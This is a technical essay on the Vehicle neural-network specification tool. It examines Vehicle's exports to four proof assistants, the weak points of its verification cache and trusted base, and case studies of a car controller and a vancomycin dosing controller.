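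Daggitt and colleagues (2026) accept that using an external language enlarges the trusted base and could introduce a mismatch in meaning between Vehicle and the proof assistant. They argue that the risk is low in practice. The Vehicle language is deliberately tiny compared with the full logic of a proof assistant, and the compiler simplifies a specification's meaning further before export by replacing each generic definition with separate versions for the concrete types in use. They also prove that the first stage of the export preserves meaning, assuming the type-checker and two other parts of the compiler are correct.

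This is a fair argument for the Agda side, which is only 772 lines in the compiler and 396 lines in Agda. It gives little reason to trust the queries. The code that connects Vehicle to verifiers and training libraries is about 60,000 lines of Haskell, and the verification part has to negate the property, split it, eliminate variables and combine the verdicts. A mistake in combining the verdicts would be enough to make Vehicle accept a controller that breaks the property. For example, a controller that returns y − 2x + 2 gives r = 2 everywhere, so the high-side query has a solution and the low-side query has none. If Vehicle counted the property as broken only when both queries had solutions, this controller would pass.

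A user can test for such errors by running `vehicle verify` on networks known to be bad. A controller that always returns 0 would expose the empty range, and the controller with r = 2 would expose the mistake in combining verdicts.

### The ONNX readers and Marabou

The hash in the cache shows that the bytes of the network file have not changed, but several programs interpret those bytes. Vehicle reads the file to check the input and output sizes, Marabou reads it to build its equations, and the software in the car reads it or something made from it.

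In 2022 Marabou could read ONNX files only through its Python interface. Daggitt and colleagues added a C++ reader that uses undocumented bindings to walk through the file and convert it to Marabou's internal form. If such a reader mistook the order of a layer's weights, Marabou would verify a different function from the one the car runs. Vehicle's type checker would not catch this if the sizes matched. The user would discover the error if Marabou returned a counterexample that did not violate the property on the real network, but a verdict that the property holds comes with no input to test. An engineer can still run many sample readings through both Marabou's version of the network and the ordinary ONNX software and compare the outputs.

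*Verifying a specification*, the Vehicle manual page on the `verify` command, warns that Vehicle does not check whether the verifier supports the network's layer types, and refers users to the verifier's documentation.

Marabou's search must also be correct. Verifiers have returned wrong answers in practice, and a later section covers recorded cases. Vehicle's `verify` command accepts only Marabou, so a user can't check a result with another verifier by changing an option. The user can instead have Vehicle write the queries in VNN-LIB, a format that other verifiers accept, and run one of those by hand. For the car, that verifier would have to allow constraints on inputs and outputs together. Certificates would be more thorough, and Daggitt and colleagues (2026) believe that they would fit into Vehicle easily.

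### Exact numbers and floating point

The rationals in the Agda proof and the reals in the Vehicle specification are both exact, and switching between them causes no problems for a ReLU network. The network in the car uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits (about seven significant digits in single precision), so the computer rounds after most operations.

Daggitt and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that using rationals in place of floating-point numbers "compromises soundness", and say they want Vehicle to support floating-point types in the future. In the core language they describe in 2026, every network is still a function on tensors of reals.

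Suppose the car's computed output can differ from the exact output by up to δ. Marabou's verdict then guarantees only that r is within 1.25 + δ. The bounds in the proof add up to exactly 3 metres, so the car's next position may be up to 3 + δ metres from the centre line, which would violate the theorem.

An engineer could repair this by verifying the network against a margin of 1.24 and showing separately that rounding changes the output by at most 0.01. Rounding would probably change the output by less than that for most networks of this size. But neither Agda nor Marabou provides the bound on rounding, and the change could exceed 0.01 in a network with very large weights that nearly cancel each other.

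A computer stores the constants in the car's queries exactly, because all of them, including 0.09375 (3/32) and 0.90625 (29/32), are fractions whose denominators are powers of 2. If the sensor error were 0.1 instead of 0.25, some constants would be rounded, and the verifier's constraint could differ slightly from the one in the specification.

### A precise meaning for queries: VNN-LIB 2.0

For a proof assistant to rely on a verdict, the query must have a definite meaning. SMT solvers have long had this through the SMT-LIB standard. In 2022 Daggitt and colleagues complained that every neural network verifier used its own incompatible format, and called for a common one. The verifiers in the annual competition VNN-COMP now share a format called VNN-LIB, but its first version had no formal grammar, types or formal semantics, and verifiers implemented incompatible variants of it.

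Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out a new version that has all three. Daggitt is one of the authors. Under their syntax, the car's high-side query looks like this, after a line with the version number:

```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.09375))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.90625))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.09375))
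(assert (<= X[1] 0.90625))
(assert (<= (+ (* -16.0 X[0]) (* 8.0 X[1]) (* -1.0 Y[0])) -5.25))
```

A query is satisfiable if some inputs, together with the outputs the network computes from them, make all the assertions true.

The phrase "the values that the network computes" is hard to define because a VNN-LIB query refers to a separate ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal semantics. An SMT-LIB query, by contrast, contains the whole problem. A working group began writing a formal semantics for part of ONNX in 2024 and had not announced a release date by 2026. Roy and colleagues deal with this by defining a network theory, which lists what a file format must supply before queries about it have a meaning. The list includes the number types, a rule for deciding whether a file matches a declared type, and the mathematical function that each file computes. The standard then defines the meaning of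 a query for any network theory, so a change to ONNX requires an update to the network theory but not to the query language.

The declared type determines which arithmetic the query is about. If X and Y have type `float32`, the query is about the network as ONNX defines it on single-precision numbers. The type `real`, used in the example, explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers, and whoever writes the query accepts that the answer may be wrong for the network as it runs. Roy and colleagues chose this arrangement because many existing verifiers already reason about real numbers, so excluding them would have been impractical, and because version 1.0 gave users no way to state which arithmetic they expected. A query that uses `real` must use it throughout.

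The type `real` is correct for the car because `safe` is a statement about exact numbers. A `float32` query would be more useful, but its result would not match the current Agda statement, which uses rationals. Using that result would require Vehicle to export a statement about floating-point numbers and the developer to account for rounding in the induction.

Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, with its syntax, type rules and semantics, to make sure that the definitions fit together. They offer the result as a basis for proofs about the tools that read or write queries. They do not prove anything about Vehicle's compiler.

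For the car, such a proof would be short. Let f be the real-valued function that the network file computes, and assume neither query has a solution. Take readings x and y between −3.25 and 3.25, and suppose r is at least 1.25. Set x0 = (x + 4)/8 and x1 = (y + 4)/8. Both lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the condition on r becomes the last assertion of the query above. So x0 and x1 solve the high-side query, which contradicts the assumption. The same steps with the low-side query rule out r ≤ −1.25.

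Agda could check this argument by postulating that the two queries have no solutions and deriving `safe` from that. The trusted base would then no longer include eliminating variables, splitting the property or combining the verdicts. If the queries contained the empty range, the proof would fail, because x0 and x1 would not satisfy the range constraints. The proof would still rely on assumptions about the verifier, the rounding and the meaning of the ONNX file.

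### What the cache protects

The previous steps concern whether the verdict was right when Marabou gave it. The cache is supposed to ensure that it still applies later. According to the Vehicle manual, it contains not only the queries and the hashes of the networks and datasets, but also a hash of the specification and, for each property, a separate file that records whether the property was true or false. The manual documents protection against some later changes but not others:

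| Change after Vehicle creates the cache | Documented check |
|---|---|
| New weights in the network file | `validate` fails because the hash differs |
| New location or name for the network, a dataset or the specification | `validate` fails |
| Edited specification | Hash stored, but the description of `validate` mentions rehashing only networks and datasets |
| Edited query, before a separate verification run | None |
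| Edited or replaced result file | None |
| Correction of a bug in Marabou | None |

The hashes protect against accidents such as retraining a network and forgetting to verify it again. They offer little protection against someone who wants to mislead, since anyone who can write to the cache can copy a result file from a successful run or change the stored hashes along with the network.

The last row matters even if everyone is honest. Unless the user gives a location, Vehicle runs whichever program named Marabou it finds on the search path, and it can pass extra options to that program. The manual does not list the verifier's version among the cache's contents, and the generated Agda file records the versions of Vehicle and Agda in a comment, but not Marabou's. If Marabou's developers discover that some release gave wrong verdicts, a reader can't tell from the cache or the Agda file whether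 the car proof is affected, and `validate` will go on accepting the old result.

The network file must also stay unchanged during the verification run. Vehicle loads it from disk repeatedly and, according to its manual, does not detect changes made during the run. Suppose the file contains the controller y − 2x + 2 when Marabou answers the low-side query, and a training script then overwrites it with y − 2x − 2. With the first controller r is always 2, so Marabou finds no solution to the low-side query. With the second r is always −2, so it finds no solution to the high-side query. Vehicle would conclude that the property holds, although both controllers violate it everywhere. Whether `validate` would detect the change depends on when Vehicle computed the hash, which the manual does not explain.

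Another program is unlikely to overwrite the network file during the car's 20-second run, but this could easily happen during a run that takes days on a machine where people are still training networks. Copying the network to a file that no other program writes to removes the risk.

The cache also covers only the file on the developer's disk. Daggitt and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers often deploy networks on custom chips. If a tool converts the network for such a chip, for instance by rounding its weights to fewer digits, the car runs a different function even though the hash of the original file still matches.

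### The exported file and Agda

The theorem also depends on the text of the exported Agda file. In the 2022 version, a careless or malicious user could change the statement of `safe` and Vehicle would not detect it. The developers stored a hash of the file, but an Agda macro could not determine which file it was running in, so Vehicle could not locate the file to check it. They hoped a future version of Agda would fix this.

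The problem probably still exists. In the file that Daggitt and colleagues print in 2026, the macro receives only the location of the cache, and the manual does not mention a check on the exported text. The file now begins with a comment warning users not to edit it by hand.

A small edit to a definition can make `safe` state more than Marabou checked. Suppose someone changes 5/4 to 1/4 in the definition of `WithinMargin`. The macro would still succeed, because the network and the stored verdict are unchanged, but `safe` would now state that r is within 0.25. The margin formula, H − D − 3E, gives 2 − 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 for a road of half-width 2. The developer could then prove that the car stays on a road 4 metres wide, although Marabou checked only the margin for a road 6 metres wide. A reviewer can find such edits by exporting the specification again and comparing the two files.

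Agda saves the results of checking a file to disk and normally reuses them while the source text stays the same. A developer may therefore retrain the network, restart Agda and still see the theorem accepted. Running `vehicle validate` as a separate step avoids this, as does Agda's `--ignore-interfaces` option, which makes it check the files afresh. The Vehicle manual links to a proposed change in Agda that would run the macro at every check.

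The macro needs the option `--allow-exec`, which lets Agda run only programs that the user has listed as trusted. Agda rejects this option in combination with `--safe`, so the option also marks a file whose acceptance may depend on something other than Agda's rules. Agda will still accept `safe` if the listed program is an old version of Vehicle, or a script with the same name that always reports success.

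A reviewer who doubts the stored files can delete the cache and the exported module, then rerun `vehicle verify`, `vehicle export` and Agda from the specification and the network. This rules out stale results and later edits as causes of a false theorem. But the new run uses the same compiler, ONNX readers and verifier, so it would probably repeat any errors they caused.

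## One specification in four proof assistants

Vehicle can export the car's specification to Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Daggitt and colleagues (2026) proved in all four that the car never leaves the road. Marabou's verdict on the two queries does not depend on the proof assistant, but the proof assistants differ in how they import it, and so in how much a reader of the finished theorem can find out about it.

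| Proof assistant | Network | Property `safe` | Numbers | Hash check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | Postulated function | Postulate, or a term from a macro that reads the cache | Rationals | With a cache |
| Rocq | Parameter | Axiom, or a lemma closed by a tactic that reads the cache | Reals | With a cache |
| Isabelle/HOL | Parameter of a locale | Assumption of the locale | Reals | None |
| Imandra | Opaque function | Axiom | Reals | None |

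### Rocq: an axiom or a lemma

With shortened names, as before, the main lines of the Rocq file are:

```
Parameter R : realType.
Parameter controller : Input -> Output.
Axiom safe : forall x, inRange x -> withinMargin x.
```

`Parameter` and `Axiom` declare something without defining or proving it. The line with `R` introduces the real numbers through an interface from MathComp Analysis, a Rocq library for calculus. The Rocq property therefore covers all real readings, while the Agda property covers only rational ones. The same export would work for a network that contains tanh.

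Running `Print Assumptions` on the Rocq car theorem should list `safe`, `controller` and `R`, along with any axioms the libraries use. Rocq prints each name with its type, so the reader can see what the proof assumes about the network. The list does not identify the ONNX file or the verifier.

According to the current Vehicle manual, an export with the `--cache` option contains a lemma in place of the axiom. A single tactic, `vehicle_validate`, proves the lemma by running `vehicle validate` and accepting the stored verdict if the hashes still match. This is a recent addition, as an earlier edition of the manual listed the missing cache as a limitation of the Rocq export.

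Calling `safe` a lemma suggests that Rocq has checked more than it has, because the tactic, like Agda's macro, has to rely on an axiom somewhere. What Print Assumptions lists depends on how the developers wrote the tactic. If it used a general axiom that proves any statement, Print Assumptions would list that axiom instead of `safe`, and the reader would have to search the source files to learn what the proof assumes about the car. The plain axiom could be clearer for a reader who mainly wants to know the assumptions.

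Like Agda, Rocq stores the results of checking a file, so after the network is retrained, Rocq still accepts the car theorem until someone recompiles the exported file.

### Isabelle: a hypothesis

The Isabelle export declares no axiom for `safe`. It contains a locale, which is a named group of parameters and assumptions about them:

```
locale CarSpec =
  fixes controller :: "Input ⇒ Output"
  assumes safe: "∀x. inRange controller x ⟶ withinMargin controller x"
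```

Vehicle defines `inRange` and `withinMargin` outside the locale, where there is no controller to refer to, so both take the controller as an extra argument. (`inRange` ignores it.)

Inside the locale, a developer can use `controller` and `safe` as freely as in Rocq. Outside it, Isabelle adds the assumption to every theorem as a premise. The car theorem becomes a statement that for every controller, if `CarSpec` holds, then a car with that controller is on the road after any list of valid wind shifts and sensor errors. This is the right half of the split proof, ∀f. ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))). The reader can see the assumption about the network in the theorem itself, without running a command.

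An axiom affects what every file that imports it can prove, including files unrelated to the car. A locale only defines a predicate, here `CarSpec`, and the kernel checks every theorem that has this predicate as a premise. With the swapped limits from earlier, 1.25 < r < −1.25, the axiom exported to Rocq would imply 1.25 < −1.25, from which any statement can be proved. In Isabelle, a developer could prove a contradiction inside the locale, but outside it the result would be "if `CarSpec` holds of a controller, then False". This theorem is correct, and it is useful because it shows that no controller can meet the specification.

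A developer can later remove the premise by interpreting the locale, which means supplying a particular function and a proof that `CarSpec` holds of it. The formula −16·x0 + 8·x1 + 4 would satisfy the specification, because it makes r zero everywhere. Isabelle then provides every theorem of the locale for this function without the premise, and the generated file needs no edits.

Daggitt and colleagues suggest doing the same with a trained network. The developer would define the network as a function in Isabelle, import the verifier's proof that it has the property, and interpret the locale with the function and the proof. The car theorem would then hold for the actual weights without having to trust Vehicle or Marabou. This requires defining the network in Isabelle, which the current export avoids.

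The step from the theorem to the real car happens outside Isabelle. Vehicle's Isabelle export does not use the verification cache, so the file is the same whether Marabou proved the property or never ran. According to the Vehicle manual, users must keep the file up to date with the specification themselves. If no controller could satisfy the premise, the car theorem would look the same and still be true, but it would be worthless. Interpreting the locale with the formula shows that the car's premise can be satisfied.

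Agda and Rocq could also use hypotheses, since an Agda module can take parameters and a Rocq section can contain hypotheses that become premises when the section ends. But a theorem about every controller is not tied to a particular network file whose hash a macro could check, so a hypothesis alone would lose the link that the cache provides. A developer could keep that link by proving the car theorem for an arbitrary controller and then applying it to the postulated one.

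The rest of the Isabelle file deals with tensor shapes. Isabelle has no dependent types (types that can contain values such as a length), so its tensor type does not record a tensor's shape. Adding two tensors of different shapes gives `undefined`, an unspecified value. If the controller's output had only the general tensor type, a developer could not show that it has a first entry. Vehicle therefore defines a separate type for each shape, such as tensors with two entries, and generates the proof Isabelle requires that each type is not empty. It also generates automatic conversions between these types and the general one to keep the formulas readable.

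### Imandra: an opaque function and an axiom

Imandra is an industrial proof assistant, and firms such as Goldman Sachs and Citi use it to verify financial software. Its modelling language is based on a subset of the programming language OCaml. The car's export comes down to two lines:

```
let controller : input -> output = () [@@opaque]
axiom safe x = in_range x ==> within_margin x
```

The attribute `opaque` hides the function's body, which is only a placeholder here, so the definition gives Imandra only the controller's type. The axiom has the same global effect as Rocq's. Vehicle does not connect Imandra to the cache either, so a reader who finds the axiom in the generated module has to ask the developer which network it refers to.

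The types `input` and `output` both mean "tensor of real numbers" of any size, so the axiom also covers arrays of the wrong length. This probably does no harm for the car, because the rescaling builds a new array with two entries and passes that to the network. In a specification without rescaling, the axiom would also constrain the network's output on inputs that the network cannot accept and Marabou never checked. No real run of the network would contradict the axiom on those inputs, but developers of a system proof should add the length condition themselves.

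### Conditions that a proof assistant can compute

For Rocq as for Agda, the compiler has to decide which of a specification's `Bool` expressions can stay computable and which must become propositions, statements that someone has to prove. Daggitt and colleagues explain the problem with this example:

```
@network
f : Real -> Real

neg : Bool -> Bool
neg b = not b

calc : Real -> Real
calc x = if neg (x <= 0) then 0 else 1

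@property
safe : Bool
safe = neg (forall x . calc x <= f x)
```

The function `calc` returns 0 for positive numbers and 1 for all others. The property is that calc x ≤ f x fails for at least one x, where f is the network. A network that always returns 0 has this property because calc(−1) is 1, but one that always returns 1 does not.

The specification uses `neg` twice. In `calc`, it appears in the condition of an "if", so the proof assistant must be able to compute the result, which it can because x ≤ 0 compares two known numbers. In `safe`, `neg` applies to a statement about all real numbers and about a network that the proof assistant cannot run. No procedure inside Agda or Rocq can decide this statement, so it and its negation must be propositions. A single exported version of `neg` would therefore have the wrong type in one of these places.

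The compiler solves this by running Vehicle's ordinary type-checker again with different rules. It first replaces `not`, `<=` and the other Boolean operations with versions that can work at either level, and leaves the level open. It then checks the definitions one at a time. Nothing in the definition of `neg` determines the level, so the compiler turns the level into an extra parameter of the function. In `calc`, the condition of an "if" must be a Boolean, and this settles the level there. In `safe`, the rules require every `forall` to be a proposition, which settles the other use. Finally the compiler makes one copy of `neg` for each level in use:

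```
negBool : Bool → Bool
negBool b = not b

negProp : Set → Set
negProp b = ¬ b
```

`Set` is Agda's name for the type of such propositions. In the exported file, `calc` uses `negBool` and `safe` uses `negProp`. If a specification has a `forall` in the condition of an `if`, the two requirements conflict, and Vehicle should report an error instead of generating a file that Agda would reject.

Isabelle and Imandra need this distinction less. Isabelle/HOL uses one type, `bool`, for both computable conditions and quantified statements. In Imandra, every proposition is an executable function that returns true or false, and the free variable x in the car's axiom stands for "for all x". A free variable would not be enough for the example above, where the negation is outside the quantifier. All four exports start from the same intermediate version of the specification, so Vehicle presumably rejects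 a quantified "if" for Isabelle too, even though Isabelle could express it.

Daggitt and colleagues state a soundness theorem for this step. If the translation succeeds on a well-typed specification s and produces s′, then s′ is well typed and identical to s except in its Boolean expressions. Each Boolean expression in s corresponds to one or more expressions in s′ with the same meaning. In the example, `not b` corresponds to both `not b` and `¬ b`.

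The proof is a short argument on paper that assumes the type-checker, the constraint solvers and the step that makes the copies are all sound. Those programs do the work, so the theorem mainly shows that the method is right, not that the code is. The proof also assumes that the Boolean and propositional versions of each operation agree. In the listing that Daggitt and colleagues print, the Boolean version of implication is `Or`. Taken literally, this would turn "x ≤ 0 implies x ≤ 1" into "x ≤ 0 or x ≤ 1", which is false for x = 5 although the implication is true. This is probably a misprint, and it could not affect the car example, because the only implication there is under a `forall` and so becomes a proposition.

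### Missing brackets in the Rocq file

The soundness theorem covers the translation to the intermediate version. Each proof assistant has a separate function that then writes that version out as text, and the theorem does not cover these functions.

The Rocq file that Daggitt and colleagues print in their appendix suggests that an error has occurred at exactly this point. The rescaling in the specification is (x + 4)/8. The Agda and Imandra files have the same formula, but in the Rocq file the body of the definition is

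```
x^^i + const_t (4 : R) / const_t (8 : R)
```

where `x^^i` is a reading and `const_t` turns a number into a tensor. Rocq applies division before addition, as in school algebra, so this is x + 4/8, or x + 0.5. The earlier example of an export that drops a pair of brackets had the same result.

With this definition, the Rocq axiom `safe` describes the network's output on inputs between −2.75 and 3.75, but Marabou checked the network on inputs between 0.09375 and 0.90625. The axiom can therefore be false for a good controller. For example, the formula −16·x0 + 8·x1 + 4 gives r = 0 for all readings when the rescaling is right. With readings of 2 and 1, the Rocq definition would pass it 2.5 and 1.5, and the output would be −24. Then r = −24 + 4 − 1 = −21, far outside the margin of 1.25.

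The axiom causes no contradiction in Rocq, since some other function satisfies it, and the induction goes through as in the earlier example. But Marabou's result does not justify the axiom that the resulting theorem depends on.

The brackets might have been lost when Daggitt and colleagues prepared the appendix, rather than in the compiler. A user can find out by exporting the car specification and reading the line that defines the rescaling. This check can be automated with a Rocq lemma stating that the exported rescaling sends 4 to 1 and −4 to 0, which is false for x + 0.5. A few such lemmas would help catch similar errors in any of the four proof assistants. They would take little work because the exported definitions, unlike the postulated network, can be evaluated.

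### The case for keeping the network outside

Most tools that connect automatic solvers to proof assistants or verification languages let the user write the specification in the host language, as SMTCoq does in Coq. Daggitt and colleagues chose a separate language for Vehicle and kept the network out of the proof assistant, and they give six arguments for doing so.

Four of these concern the limits of proof assistants: the size of trained networks, the difficulty of compiling properties with large inputs, and the lack of support for training libraries and for custom chips. Earlier attempts to represent trained networks in Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra all had problems with slow type-checking and verification, and Daggitt warns in his slides that just writing the network down may crash the proof assistant. When the input is an image, the property can expand to millions of variables and constraints.

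The remaining two arguments are about who benefits from the work. If developers built the training and verification code inside Rocq, Isabelle users could not use it. Machine learning engineers might also want to train and verify a network against a specification without any interest in a system proof, and they are more likely to do so through Vehicle's Python bindings than in a proof assistant.

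Retraining is another reason not to encode the network in the proof assistant. In their seminar talk *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) treat retraining as the main challenge in exporting to proof assistants. Engineers retrain networks, so a copy inside the proof assistant would not be the authoritative version. The talk presents hashing and the cache as the alternative to encoding the network.

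These arguments make a good case for a specification language outside the proof assistant, but a weaker one for leaving the verifier's verdict unchecked. Vehicle could keep its language, its Python bindings and its connection to PyTorch, and still pass a certificate from the verifier to the proof assistant. Only the arguments about size count against this, because the proof assistant needs the network's weights to check that a certificate is about that network. Size may rule out this check for an image classifier with tens of millions of weights, but a controller with two inputs and one output could be quite small.

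Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge one drawback besides the larger trusted base. The network is only a name in the proof assistant, so no proof there can use its internal structure. They know of no practical system that needs such a proof, and they hypothesize that if one turned up, its network would split into parts that an author could specify separately.

### The cost of adding a proof assistant

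To support another proof assistant, Vehicle's developers write a companion library in it, with tensors and any other missing definitions, and a function in the Haskell compiler that prints specifications in its syntax. A macro or tactic that consults the cache is optional. Daggitt and colleagues report these sizes, in lines of code:

| | Agda | Rocq | Isabelle/HOL | Imandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
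| Tensor library | 192 | 939 | 783 (already existed) | 1,055 |
| Other code in the proof assistant | 204 | 219 | 178 | 684 |
| Haskell code in Vehicle | 772 | 720 | 981 | 862 |
| Uses the verification cache | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The paper gives a second size for Imandra's tensor library, 1,739 lines in five files. This is the sum of the two Imandra figures for tensors and other code, so it probably covers the whole companion library. The paper's conclusion also gives an average of 775 lines of code per proof assistant, but the average in the table is about 1,060, or about 870 without the tensor library that Isabelle already had.

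Most of the work in Rocq and Imandra concerns tensors. An earlier version of the Rocq export represented a tensor as nested lists of fixed length, and the Vehicle manual advised users to state properties entry by entry to avoid tensor arithmetic. The new Rocq library stores each tensor as a matrix, so it can reuse algebraic laws already proved for matrices in MathComp. For instance, the proof that entry-by-entry multiplication distributes over addition takes one line. MathComp has since adopted the library, so Rocq users can use it without Vehicle.

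Daggitt estimates that adding a new proof assistant takes 800 lines of "fairly formulaic" Haskell and 200 lines in the proof assistant. The table supports the Haskell figure, but the 200-line figure is realistic only where a tensor library already exists or a very basic one is enough.

All four exports share the 60,000 lines of Haskell that connect Vehicle to verifiers and training libraries, along with 4,000 lines of Python. Daggitt and colleagues use this shared code to measure how much work a separate language saves. The measure is rough, since a tool built for one proof assistant and one verifier would need less code than Vehicle's general system. But the four printing functions together have only 3,335 lines, so supporting a new proof assistant would take little additional code.

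The shared code also makes the four car proofs only partly independent. Each proof assistant checks the induction with its own kernel, so all four would have to miss an error in the reasoning about wind and position for it to go unnoticed. But the claim about the controller comes from the same compiler and verifier in all four proofs. If Vehicle combined Marabou's verdicts wrongly, all four proof assistants would accept a property that the network lacks.

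Vehicle did not support Lean in the summer of 2026. Its manual describes exports to Agda, Rocq and Isabelle, and Daggitt's slides of June 2026 add only Imandra. *TORCHLEAN* (2026), which defines neural networks inside Lean, is a separate project. Like Agda and Rocq, Lean has dependent types and separates Booleans from propositions, so Vehicle's intermediate version should suit it without changes. Vehicle still lacks a companion library for Lean and the function that prints Lean code.

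## A drug-dosing controller in Rocq

Daggitt and colleagues' second case study is a device that gives a patient the antibiotic vancomycin, with a neural network choosing each dose. The proof about the car needs only school algebra because the car moves in steps, but the drug's concentration in the bloodstream changes continuously. They therefore used Rocq, which has mature libraries for the exponentials and derivatives this proof needs. The theorem is that the modelled concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the device gives. A companion paper by Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), *Vancomycert*, describes the case in more detail.

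Too little vancomycin fails to cure the infection, and too much can damage the kidneys. Sirman and colleagues cite a report that the drug damaged the kidneys of 31.7% of patients.

### The concentration formula

The model treats the body as one container of fluid (a one-compartment model). A patient swallows a dose D, the blood absorbs it, and the body eliminates it. After a time t, the concentration is

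C(D, t) = D·ka / (Vd·(ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t))

where ka is the absorption rate, ke the elimination rate and Vd the volume of the container. The two rates must differ, or the formula divides by zero. The exported Rocq file sets ka = 4.5, ke = 3.5 and Vd = 10, without units, which gives 0.45·D·(e^(−3.5t) − e^(−4.5t)).

The concentration starts at 0, rises to a single peak and then falls. At the peak the derivative is zero, so ka·e^(−ka·t) = ke·e^(−ke·t), which gives t = ln(ka/ke)/(ka − ke). With these values the peak comes at t = ln(9/7), about 0.251, and its height is about 0.0415·D. A dose of 700 therefore raises the concentration by at most about 29.

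The device gives doses at regular intervals of length ttd ("time to dose"). After doses D₀ to Dₙ the total concentration is

C_Σ(t) = Σ max(0, C(Dᵢ, t − i·ttd)), summed over i from 0 to n.

Before the device gives dose i, the time t − i·ttd is negative, and so is the formula's value. The maximum replaces that meaningless value with 0.

Elimination in this model is proportional to the concentration, so the effects of separate doses add up and this sum is exact. It therefore gives the theorem no extra safety margin, although both papers call it an over-approximation on the grounds that the body eliminates the drug faster when the total is higher.

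### The network property

When the device is about to give a dose, some concentration c is already present. The dose is safe if c plus the new dose's peak stays within the limit C_safe. Writing f for the function that chooses the dose, the network property ψ is

c + C(f(c), ln(ka/ke)/(ka − ke)) ≤ C_safe, for every c from 0 to C_safe.

The exponentials in ψ depend only on the patient's constants, so for a given patient the peak is a fixed number times the dose. With a limit of 30, as in the exported file, ψ is roughly c + 0.0415·f(c) ≤ 30, a linear constraint on one input and the output that Marabou can handle. It allows a dose of about 720 when the blood contains no drug, and about 240 when the concentration is 20.

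The network takes five inputs: concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The specification requires ψ to hold for all temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, white cell counts from 7.5 to 20 thousand per microlitre, ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kg. For the system proof, the developers fix the last four inputs to get a function f of the concentration alone.

### The two cases of the induction

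The proof is by induction on the number of doses. For a single dose, ψ is enough because c is nonnegative, so the dose's own peak is at most C_safe. For the inductive step, suppose the total has stayed within the limit so far and the device gives one more dose at time s.

If t is at or before s, the new dose contributes nothing yet, and the induction hypothesis gives the result.

If t is after s, let c′ be the total concentration at s. The device gave every earlier dose at least ttd before s, so those doses are all past their peaks and together contribute at most c′ from then on. The new dose contributes at most its peak. The network chose this dose based on c′, so ψ implies that the sum of these two bounds is within the limit.

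The second case depends on ttd being at least the time to peak. Suppose ttd is 0.1. For a concentration of 0, the network outputs a dose of 700, which ψ allows. At time 0.1 the concentration is 21, and ψ allows another dose of 210. But the concentration from the first dose is still rising, and at time 0.3 the total is about 37.

The proof also requires non-negative doses, since a negative dose would turn the curve upside down and make its "peak" the lowest point. The specification therefore has a second network property, nonNeg.

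### Marabou, CoqInterval and 1,200 lines of Rocq

The network has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes and one output node, with about 9,100 weights. Each node has a ReLU, for a total of 193. Sirman and colleagues generated training data by simulating 50 patients for 24 days under a rule-based dosing program. They did not evaluate how well the network treats patients, because they wanted only to show that a network can be trained to meet the specification. Marabou confirmed that this network meets the specification.

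The exponentials at the peak are usually irrational, and Vehicle has no way to write them. The user works out a lower and an upper bound for each and passes these to Vehicle as parameters:

| Exponential at the peak | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| e^(−ke·t) | 0.4149 | 0.4150 |
| e^(−ka·t) | 0.3227 | 0.3228 |

To be safe, the specification must overestimate the peak. It uses the upper bound of the first term and the lower bound of the second, giving 0.45·(0.4150 − 0.3227), or about 0.04154 per unit of dose. The true value is about 0.04149, so the rounding lowers the permitted dose by about 0.1%. If ka were smaller than ke, the factor in front would be negative and the bounds would have to be swapped, so the specification uses an "if" to choose between the two cases. *Vancomycert* reverses these cases in its prose, but its code is right.

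Rocq, not Vehicle, checks the four bounds, using the `interval` tactic from the CoqInterval library. The tactic proves that a real expression lies between two given numbers by computing with ranges instead of single values. For example, ln(9/7) lies between 0.2513 and 0.2514, so e^(−3.5·ln(9/7)) lies between 0.4148 and 0.4150. This range is too wide to prove the lower bound of 0.4149. With one more digit, the logarithm lies between 0.25131 and 0.25132 and the exponential between 0.41494 and 0.41496, which proves the bound.

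According to *Proving Tight Bounds on Univariate Expressions in Coq*, the tactic also uses Taylor expansions and performs all its computations inside Coq's logic. Melquiond (2022), in *Formal Proofs and Numerical Computations*, adds that it needs no axioms except those that define the real numbers. Rocq therefore recomputes the bounds itself, whereas the network property is a postulate that it does not check.

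This check can catch a serious mistake, such as typing 0.0415 instead of 0.4150 for the first upper bound. The estimated peak would then be negative and would fall further as the dose increased, so Marabou would accept doses that are far too large. But the interval tactic could not prove that the exponential is at most 0.0415, and the Rocq proof would stop there.

The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long, calls interval 10 times, and uses about 200 definitions and lemmas from the libraries. Most of it is algebra, inequalities and derivatives, used to show where the concentration peaks and that it falls afterwards. The developers also had to prove that wherever two functions differ, the derivative of their maximum is the derivative of the larger one. MathComp Analysis has since adopted this last proof.

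Daggitt and colleagues say that Isabelle already has most of the mathematics this proof needs, but Agda does not. Imandra's standard libraries lack exponentials, logarithms, limits and derivatives.

### What happens near the limit

ψ could not go to Marabou as it stands, because Marabou does not support strict inequalities. The negation of "at most 30" is "more than 30", which Vehicle has to relax to "at least 30". Sirman and colleagues call this relaxation unsound. For a verdict that the property holds, it errs on the safe side, since relaxing a query can only add solutions. The trouble is false counterexamples. When c is exactly 30, a dose of 0 gives a total of exactly 30, which satisfies the relaxed query, so no network could ever pass.

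The developers therefore split the property at 99% of the limit:

| Property | Concentration | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| safeFar | 0 to 29.7 | c + estimated peak < 30 |
| safeNear | 29.7 to 30 | dose < 0.001 |
| nonNeg | 0 to 30 | dose > 0 |

The last row is strict for the same reason. The final ReLU often outputs exactly 0, so the developers add a small constant to the network's output when they export it.

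The changes conflict with ψ. At a concentration of 30, nonNeg requires a positive dose but ψ allows none, so postulating both about the same function would introduce a contradiction. Sirman and colleagues avoid this by counting every dose below 0.001 as 0, and report a Rocq proof that safeFar and safeNear then imply the original property. The software in a real device would have to ignore such doses too, although failing to do so would cause little harm, since each adds at most 0.00004 to the concentration.

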